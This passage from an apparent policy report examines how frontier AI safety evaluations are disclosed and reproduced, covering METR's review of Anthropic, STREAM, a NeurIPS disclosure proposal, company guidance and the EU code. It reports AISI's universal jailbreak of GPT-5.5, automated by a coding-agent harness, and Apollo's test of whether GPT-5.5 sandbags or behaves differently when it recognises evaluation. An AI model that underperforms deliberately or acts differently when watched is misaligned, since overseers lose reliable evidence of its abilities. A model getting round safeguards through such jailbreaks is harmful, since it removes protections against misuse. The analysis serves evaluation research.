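The concentration on easily checked tasks is probably the most serious of these. METR limits its finding of a doubling to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Much research work is messier, such as deciding which question is worth a month of computing. In METR's new test suite, models did worse on tasks that required judgement. If half of what matters for AI research were well specified and improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while the rest still improved at the old rate, the average would be 1.45 times the old rate. The one-half share is arbitrary, but the example shows that a doubling on the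 index need not mean a doubling in everything Anthropic cares about.

If Anthropic's baseline was unusually slow because the company was behind other developers in 2023, catching up by adopting known methods would raise its index quickly without any contribution from AI. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models is consistent with both this explanation and METR's other one, tuning to benchmarks.

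Anthropic's position comes mainly from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He stressed METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but promised a report in the following weeks with the company's own analysis and a statement of where it stood relative to its policy.

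McCandlish's point about autonomy is more relevant to the current danger than to the threshold. METR had already criticised the February report for treating full automation as the main thing to watch for, when AI assistance could speed up research well before that.

METR also looked for limits that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computation or data, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. Some commentators have nevertheless extrapolated the trend, and thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding supports the weaker claim that further acceleration is a real risk, but one year of data with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is not enough to predict when full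 recursive self-improvement will happen.

### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

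According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details of training methods. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the decision, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

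Secrecy makes it especially hard for outsiders to check what caused the speed-up. Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy applies to whatever is driving the speed-up, which is the information outsiders need to judge how much of it is due to AI. They can see that the index rose faster, but not most of the evidence behind the estimate that AI caused about 80% of the increase. That share helps determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

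An outside reader can still check some things:

| Part of the argument | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index | Fit new lines to the points on METR's published chart, including those for internal models, but not check the scores themselves |
| Computation was not the cause | Rely on METR |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Recalculate the verdict with other shares, but not test the 80% |
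| No significant limits in the next 12 months | Rely on METR, because Anthropic removed the analysis of particular limits |
| From the figures to a verdict | Redo it in full under any rule |

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The missing evidence might not settle the matter, because according to METR much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same access might well arrive at 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

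In Gundersen's terms, METR came close to reproducing Anthropic's analysis of the August data, since its estimate of 1.97 agrees with a private estimate of just under two, but it did not reproduce the public interpretation. Nobody else can repeat METR's own analysis. Fithian and others could repeat its earlier analysis of time horizons because METR had published the recorded runs.

The terms were still better for the public than those of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. They also allowed METR to reveal that Anthropic was less certain in its private August report than in the public one. The public report did not disclose that Anthropic thought it might already be past a factor of two.

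## Proposed disclosure rules for safety claims

METR could read Anthropic's private estimates before it judged the public ones, but most readers of a system card have only what the developer published. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury tested whether readers could reproduce developers' claims from the information released alongside them. Chaudhury applied a six-field rubric to 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

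Most of the other claims failed the audit because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or readers had no access to the relevant parts of the evaluation. A developer can fix ambiguous wording and an incomplete description by writing another page or two. Providing access is harder because the developer must hand over a model, a set of tasks or a record of runs. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and a different rubric would give a different percentage. An unverifiable claim may still be true, but a sceptical reader had no direct way to check roughly four in five of the claims.

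### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The STREAM standard, which deals mainly with wording and procedure, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 questions cover the danger a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's ability, how the model and people scored, and what the developer concluded. Some questions are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to a given test.

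A few of the questions bear directly on thresholds, and a developer that answered all of them would have published most of a decision rule. A report should state which results would rule the dangerous capability in or out. It should also state what would falsify its conclusion, and whether the developer wrote that down before testing. Finally, it should state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

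STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a poorly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well. It also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, so it would not have applied to Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because the model version, the harness or the tasks may be private.

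Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the checklist with three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed then available: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. Individually, on their best-reported tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

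The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores measure how much the reports left out and do not show that any company refused to comply. All three graders had helped write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment, which makes simple misreadings less likely.

One of their examples shows how an unreported choice can hide a change in ability. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A team that repeated OpenAI's version would probably have found no progress again. SecureBio's advice came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed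 it, but it could have warned readers that scores on the easier version might have reached their ceiling.

Reed and colleagues also added the human scores that Google DeepMind had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of its six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

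Every report failed the same seven criteria. No developer printed a sample question from any of its tests, gave a full account of its elicitation, or specified what would have falsified its conclusions. The last omission has persisted. In November 2026 thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not reach the CB-2 level for biological and chemical weapons, but asked what higher result would have changed the verdict. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the plans made by teams using it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders cannot tell whether 30 days, or any other number, would have led Anthropic to judge the model above the threshold.

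When details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, would add what computing resources and data the evaluators had and who reviewed their work. A reader could use such a card to judge how much time went into the statement and whether the evaluators ran tests or only read documents.

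### Matching the strength of a claim to the disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to limit what authors may conclude from evidence they withhold. Their rule would apply to papers that use results to argue that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release. A paper that only reports a benchmark score would be exempt. The rule would also apply to any paper that reports tests of whether a model of any size can help with weapons, hack autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically, so that authors can't avoid the rule by testing a small model.

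Authors would list every safety claim in an inventory, with the materials a reader needs to evaluate it. Each claim would have a scope statement covering four matters: which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which parts of the surrounding system were switched on, and what uncertainty remains. They would then ask for one of three levels of disclosure:

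| Level | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, rubrics, data and model version, enough for a rerun | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is feasible | The evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for redactions to everyone else | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
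| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for withholding the evidence | Background only |

Under the restricted level, authors could still report that they ran a test and what they think of it, but they could not use it to conclude that the model is below a threshold. There is a strong case for this limit because a "below" claim depends on how hard the testers tried, which outsiders could not see.

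The limit also covers claims that a model has crossed a threshold, which seems too strict. One genuine success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and a developer with secret evidence of danger should say so. But the practical harm would be small, because the rule governs what a conference paper may conclude, and a company could still treat its model as dangerous.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give working tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as an example of evidence that may be too dangerous even for confidential review. If so, developers could not make "below" claims in a paper about the risk they most want to rule out unless they found reviewers they trusted with the material. The rule is presumably meant to push them to find such reviewers.

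### What a confidential panel could check

The proposal includes an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B, with three claims:

- C1, controlled: the model does not exceed a danger level called CCL-3, or medium uplift, on 2,400 private prompts about CBRN weapons.
- C2, public: after safety training, the model refuses 94% of the prompts in a public set, up from 71% before.
- C3, restricted: 90 days of monitoring suggest no escalation of incidents.

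Anyone could rerun C2, but it does little to support C1. C2 concerns the model's refusals, whereas C1 concerns its capabilities, which the invented authors tested with refusals relaxed and other safeguards off. The paper's title says that refusal training reduces uplift to below the threshold. None of the three claims shows this, because C1 gives no result for the model before that training. An inventory makes such a mismatch easier to notice, even for a reviewer who never sees the private prompts.

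A confidential panel would receive enough to check most of C1:

| Part of C1 | What the panel gets | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tested system | An identifier for the checkpoint, and access to it | Whether the same prompts give similar answers from the same model |
| Measured quantity | All prompts, the grading rubrics and the score for each prompt | Whether the prompts concern real dangers and the grades are fair |
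| Cut-off | The definition of CCL-3 and the reasons for it | Whether the level is sensible and matches the prompts |
| Decision rule | No explicit rule | Only whether the authors' reasoning is acceptable |
| Verdict | The summary score and all of the above | Whether "does not exceed" follows |

The panel in the example finds C1 adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. The study used plain prompts, without the tools and repeated steps that an agent would have. It did not test whether the model behaved differently when it recognised that it was being evaluated. The grades given by the AI model differed from those of most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200, and the threshold calculation did not account for this error.

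The public summary describes these gaps as minor, but the grading error might not be. An 8% error rate across 2,400 answers means 192 mistakes. Suppose that the model would count as exceeding CCL-3 if more than 10% of its answers gave serious help, and that the grader flagged 144 answers, or 6%. If the mistakes fell equally in both directions, the true figure would still be 6%. If every mistake was a dangerous answer that the grader passed as harmless, the true figure would be 336 answers, or 14%, and the model would count as exceeding CCL-3. Readers of the public summary can't tell which way the errors run, though the panel could find out by looking at the 200 answers that people also graded.

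The example also contradicts itself, since the scope statement says nobody had estimated the grader's error rate. A panel with the grading data could catch such a mistake in a real submission, but a reader with only the scope statement would have no reason to suspect it.

The panel is less able to check elicitation. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for a panel of five to seven people, or roughly 6 to 12 hours each. That is enough time to read the rubrics, recalculate the result and inspect a sample of answers, but not to build a better harness and find out whether the model would then exceed CCL-3. The panel's approval would show that the test was analysed correctly, but a lack of agent tools could still make the model look less capable than it is.

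### Objections to the three levels

Some evaluations are too hazardous to share, and a rule requiring publication would either spread dangerous information or prevent the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that only the public level requires publication, and that ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in confidence. This answers the objection for most evidence. Companies have begun to share such material with selected outsiders. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives evaluators deep access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety.

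Anthropic, however, withholds some of that information because details of its computation and training are commercially sensitive, whether or not they would help an attacker. The conditions for the controlled level cover misuse, security, privacy and legal risk, but not commercial harm. Yet the proposal also allows a single reviewer to examine "proprietary but non-hazardous" evaluation systems in confidence. The proposal should specify whether a trade secret qualifies for the controlled level, because companies will certainly ask.

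A company might instead stop submitting papers. The authors answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, but this is unconvincing for threshold claims. Every verdict by OpenAI and Anthropic described so far appeared in a system card, a risk report or a company statement, and none needed a conference's approval. NeurIPS could shape these documents only by example, unless a law required the same disclosures. STREAM has an advantage here because it was written for the reports that companies already publish. The authors also say that if a company cannot meet even the controlled standard, "that is information about the claim". This is fair as long as readers treat it as information about whether anyone can check the claim, and not as evidence that the claim is false.

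Confidential reviewers could also come to favour the companies they check, or leak what they see. The proposal's main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI institutes, who serve fixed three-year terms and must recuse themselves if they have worked with the authors within five years. An appendix also admits researchers from evaluation organisations, as long as no single developer provides most of the organisation's funding. An organisation that got 40% of its money from one developer and 40% from another would qualify, so the rule does not ensure independence from the industry.

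The pool of experts is small, too. SecureBio built the virology test, which several developers use. Two SecureBio researchers helped write STREAM, and the organization now evaluates Anthropic's models. The same few people therefore set the questions, design the reporting rules and check the answers, though this overlap is no sign of bad faith. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an uneven balance of power between evaluators and companies, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. One good feature of the NeurIPS proposal is that the conference, not the developer, would choose each paper's reviewers.

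The precautions against leaks are more convincing. Reviewers would work in a secure environment run by a body that already handles sensitive material. They could not keep local copies, and a log of everything they opened would make a leak easier to trace. Because reviews would be spread over several institutions, a lenient one might approve a claim that a strict one would reject, so the conference would audit a sample of decisions for consistency.

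Finally, people may use a released model in ways that no fixed test covers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the scope statement makes the uncertainty traceable but does not remove it. They are right, but the standard is easy to satisfy. The Frontier-7B paper meets it by listing one source of uncertainty as "not estimated", another as "unmeasured" and a third as "not controlled for", and still reaches its verdict. It would also help to require an estimate of how large each unknown would have to be to change the verdict, as in the calculation with 192 grading errors.

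### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

OpenAI approached the problem from the other side in May 2026, with recommendations for the third parties who test models. It asks them to state which of three kinds of claim a test supports, because each calls for a different setup:

- For a claim about capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have.
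- For a claim that compares models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance.
- For a claim about safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of attacker could make.

Comparisons between models should use the lower of ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, and claims about capability should use the higher one.

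Safeguard tests need the same care. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that got prohibited answers to all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically across long exchanges. Someone who typed in the same requests by hand might have seen most of them refused and correctly concluded that the safeguards resist simple prompting, but missed the jailbreak. OpenAI also warns that evaluators who give themselves an unrealistic budget can make an attack look likelier or more severe than it would be.

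Reports should also give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, along with the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure it. This cost can matter more than the success rate. Even a model that succeeds in only 2% of attempts produces a success for $500 on average if each attempt costs $10. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants evaluators to describe the result as a lower bound.

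Finally, evaluators should publish their checks for problems that distort scores. They should look for cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance, broken tasks, and tasks that leaked into training data, and report how each confirmed case affected the score. These checks would have helped with most of the faulty measurements described earlier, including the FrontierMath problems with wrong answers and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

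OpenAI's list covers in detail how evaluators get a score but includes little about what a developer does with it. OpenAI does not ask for a cut-off or a rule for turning a score into a verdict. The advice is addressed to outside evaluators, but the developer usually sets the threshold and makes the decision. Even if every evaluator followed the advice perfectly, readers would still not know what result would have changed OpenAI's own verdict. OpenAI also makes the list subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", but does not call for a weaker claim when evaluators leave something out. The three-level proposal handles such omissions better.

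### A correct answer with two explanations

OpenAI cites Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 as one example of a validity check. Although warned that high scores could lead to restrictions, the model answered every question correctly in two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% correctly in another task. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test.

A second team using the same model and questions would very likely reproduce the result at least approximately, with nearly all answers correct. The two teams could still disagree about what the result means. One might conclude that GPT-5.5 does not underperform on purpose, and the other that it answered honestly because it knew researchers were testing its honesty. Both explanations predict the same scores, so rerunning the test would not show which is right.

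The published figures narrow the disagreement somewhat, because they show that GPT-5.5 also did well when it gave no visible sign of recognising the test. It got everything right in the question-and-answer tests, including the samples with no sign of awareness. In the other task, 0.4% of its answers were wrong. If samples without signs of awareness made up 48% of that task too, and all the errors were in them, their error rate would still be only about 0.8%.

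The word "visibly" leaves the second team some leeway, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The test's design is also a problem, because the warning that gives the model a motive to underperform probably also reveals that it is being tested. The comparison samples showed no such awareness. A better experiment would convey the same motive through ordinary documents the model finds during real work, though this would corroborate Apollo's finding rather than reproduce its test.

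OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to its models' reasoning records since GPT-5. If Apollo had seen only the answers, outsiders would not know about the ambiguity. A disclosure rule that covered scores but not transcripts would have produced a report that seemed clearer but was more misleading.

### Anthropic's advice on testing behaviour

OpenAI expressly left out tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers such tests. It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities. Its advice therefore applies directly to claims about safeguards and behaviour, but only by analogy to thresholds for hacking or biological weapons.

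Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic's priorities are to define what a test should measure before running it, compare AI graders with human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. The company also asks evaluators to document the configuration so that others can reproduce the results. If the imaginary Frontier-7B paper had followed this advice, it would have disclosed the 8% grading error itself and shown how the error affected the verdict.

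Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it doesn't help a person in distress. C2 in the Frontier-7B example has the same weakness. A rise in refusals from 71% to 94% may mean that the model has learned to recognise dangerous requests, or that it now refuses nearly everything about chemistry. To tell which, evaluators also need to test it on harmless requests. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

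Some of the advice makes tests more realistic but harder to repeat. Users often extract harmful information gradually, so Anthropic recommends testing with conversations in which a second AI model simulates the user and responds to each answer. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Longer conversations therefore lower the score even if the model hasn't changed. If the chance of a bad response is 1% at each turn, the model fails about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones. To repeat the test, a second team would need to know the conversation length and the exact version of the model that simulated the user, and even then no two conversations would go the same way.

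Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying for grants to study how AI affects its users, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. Anthropic also asks for enough open code and data for a third party to reproduce the results. With 100 items, a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is too much to settle a close case. With 1,000 items, the uncertainty is about three points. Anthropic meant these item counts as a rough guide for wellbeing tests and has not promised to meet them in its own threshold evaluations.

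### How the proposals cover a threshold claim

The four sets of recommendations overlap most on the tested system and the measured quantity, where testers can improve a report just by writing down what they did. They differ more on the decision rule. Only STREAM asks developers to state what would falsify their conclusion, which all three reports in the 2025 comparison failed to do. Only the three-level proposal weakens the verdict when the evidence stays secret. A developer could adopt both rules. STREAM, the three-level proposal, and OpenAI's list do not ask for a date on which a "below" verdict expires.

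| Part of the claim | STREAM | Three disclosure levels | OpenAI | Anthropic, on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested system | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation | Checkpoint, test environment, active components | Model, reasoning setting, harness, tools, safeguards, budget | The test configuration |
| Measured quantity | The relevant danger, sample item, scoring, grader agreement, human baseline | Prompts, rubric and grader, shown publicly or in confidence | What the tasks test, with checks for cheating and other distortions | A definition fixed before the test; AI graders compared with people |
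| Cut-off | Results that would rule the capability in or out | The threshold and the reasons for it | Not requested | What counts as an appropriate response, not a danger level |
| Decision rule | Uncertainty, falsification conditions and whether the developer set them in advance | Confidence intervals, but no rule for applying them | How confirmed distortions changed the score | Statistical uncertainty |
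| Verdict | A conclusion tied to the evidence, with notable disagreements | No "below threshold" from restricted evidence | "Lower bound" if the score is still rising with budget | Concerns propensity to harm, not capability thresholds |

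## Outside bodies that repeat evaluations

These recommendations are all voluntary, but some similar duties are law in the European Union. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, in order to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details and names four risks that developers must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign it must show compliance another way.

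### What the code means by "reproducible"

Developers who sign the code promise to run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is accurate for the test setting, and externally valid if the result is a usable guide to what the model does in other settings. The code defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions.

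This covers outcome reproduction and presumably analysis reproduction too. If the model solved 23 tasks instead of 20 in a second run of the invented evaluation, the result would presumably still be "consistent", though the code does not specify how close two results must be. The code leaves out interpretation reproduction, because a team that analyses the results in its own way is no longer using the same techniques. In this respect it resembles the US National Academies' definition, which Snelleman and colleagues rejected as too narrow.

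A developer can demonstrate that an evaluation is reproducible in several ways, most of which do not involve anyone repeating it. The developer can point to a successful peer review or a reproduction by a third party. It can also securely share the evaluation data, code and documentation with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or use publicly available interfaces, standards and tools.

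### What the code requires for the verdict

The code's definition of reproducibility covers only the evaluation results. Separate rules govern the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. They don't require that a second team be able to reach the same decision, but they do require most of what that team would need. For each of the four named risks, the developer must define measurable levels based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to decide. It must also add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements in the model after the test. This margin is a guard band that includes an allowance for better elicitation, which no statistical formula supplies, but the code does not specify how wide it should be.

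The developer then sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must justify the verdict, give the safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement is similar to STREAM's question about what would falsify a conclusion. The code also comes closer than STREAM to giving verdicts an expiry date, because developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, and sooner if something has seriously undermined the justification.

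The AI Office gets these reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary at most, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office may therefore be able to reproduce a verdict that other outsiders can't.

Even the AI Office may start with as few as five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the minimum the report must include. If an AI grader gets 8% of its marks wrong, as in the Frontier-7B example, the chance that five random answers include at least one grading error is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. The AI Office would need 36 answers for a 95% chance. It can ask for more examples, and should do so when the verdict is close.

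Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after releasing a model. The list of things to keep does not include the model. In 2036, an official might still be able to check the analysis of a 2026 evaluation but be unable to rerun it because the model was not kept.

### External evaluators and the two exemptions

Signatories to the code must have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's records of reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computation for long runs and reruns, and enough time. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

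A developer may skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when it has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This requires that the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and that no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk.

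The second exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on near-identical models. But the reference model may never have had an external evaluation. Any model released before the code was published in July 2025 can qualify if there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer may also disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. On a literal reading, an exempt model that completes the rest of the process can become the reference for the next one, so several small gains could add up without any outside test. The benchmarks are a weak safeguard against this, because a saturated test shows no difference between two models even when one is more dangerous.

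After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the same "similarly safe" exemption applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the signatory's rules for responsible disclosure. Those rules can delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases such as findings that would materially increase the risk.

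### The Commission's power to test models itself

Until August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI was the only public authority that had tested Mythos directly.

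On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* explains that the Office may evaluate a model if the documents it requested are not enough to show whether the developer complies with the AI Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

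Detailed rules entered into force on 10 August. They cover how developers must provide technical access and how the Commission chooses experts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that a draft let the Commission require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. With this access, the Commission could come closer to rerunning an evaluation exactly than almost any other outsider. It could test the original checkpoint if the developer had kept it. It could also have the servers add numbers in a fixed order, which removed the random variation in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment.

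The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

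The answers could let the AI Office redo a developer's analysis or question its conclusion, but they cannot show whether running the evaluation again would give the same result. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then test the model.

### Shared protocols between government institutes

If the AI Office and AISI got different scores for the same model, they would need to know whether they had run the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten members include the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out shared practice for third parties who run existing tests.

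Evaluators should keep all inputs and outputs, including those of any AI grader, and record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and every setting. According to the guidance, answers vary even at temperature zero, so evaluators should run each item several times.

Evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, because otherwise they may be measuring a difference between graders. They can vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out what each model can do, since a prompt or setting that suits one model may hold another back. Two institutes that use different prompts for this reason may both be following the guidance and still get different scores.

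Evaluators should also tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Otherwise they may pick prompts that happen to suit the tasks used for tuning, and overestimate the model's capability. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score, though it notes that the absolute number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentages.

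This split can make it harder to show that a model is below a threshold. With all 100 hacking tasks, a score of 40% was low enough for the interval rule to give "below". If only 25 tasks remain for the reported score, the model must solve seven or fewer (28%). A developer with few tasks must therefore choose between weak elicitation and an imprecise result, unless it writes more tasks.

The network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to find a badly configured server. But if evaluators look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's, their final scores will tend to match the developer's. They could reduce this bias by stating in advance which checks they will make regardless of the score.

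The guidance does not cover AI agents, safeguard tests, uplift trials or the interpretation of results. Its methods are therefore most useful for tests such as GPQA Diamond and written biology questions. They help less with The Last Ones or Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, and they do not help evaluators reach a verdict from a score.

### Confirming a result or testing it another way

Outside assessors can be useful without rerunning the developer's test. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial with novices, describes what its members do in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmatory assessments check the developer's own work. Robustness assessments examine the same safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses. (Developers also hire outsiders simply to add expertise or staff to their own testing.) The Forum's categories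 match this terminology only roughly:

| Assessment | What the assessor does | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing (confirmatory) | Reruns the developer's key tests | Outcome or analysis reproduction |
| Methodology review (confirmatory) | Checks whether the tests measure the danger | No reproduction, since nobody runs a test |
| Holistic review (confirmatory) | Checks the reasoning from results to verdict | Interpretation reproduction, if the reviewer reaches a separate verdict |
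| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Tests the model with other methods | Corroboration |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to get past the safeguards | Corroboration of a claim about safeguards |

The outside review of Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 was mainly holistic, and AISI's simulated network attack is an open-ended assessment. A holistic reviewer who sees only summaries will miss a grading error. In an open-ended assessment, the assessor runs a new test and may never discover that the developer's original test was faulty.

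The Forum says that replication can uncover errors in the original code, biased scoring and unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. But a full replication is costly and may require methods or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. Assessors therefore more often rerun only the results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold.

Two competent teams are most likely to disagree when results are close to a threshold, so a disagreement there wouldn't show that either team had made a mistake. The second run is still useful, because the teams can combine their results. Suppose a developer's model solves 42 of 100 tasks, then solves 42 of 100 new tasks of the same kind when an outside team tests it. Each result alone gives "cannot rule out", since the 95% interval reaches 52%. Together the model has solved 84 of 200, the interval ends at 49%, and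 the verdict becomes "below". This assumes that both teams tested the same system equally well. If both used a poor harness, combining their results would make a wrong answer look more certain.

The Forum's members are AI developers, and its report leaves developers a lot of control. It lets them decide when and how deeply outsiders test a model, and it recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. It also allows a sufficiently independent team inside the company to do an open-ended assessment. Such a team may find real problems, but it would not count as an external evaluator under the EU code.

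### The evidence from other sciences

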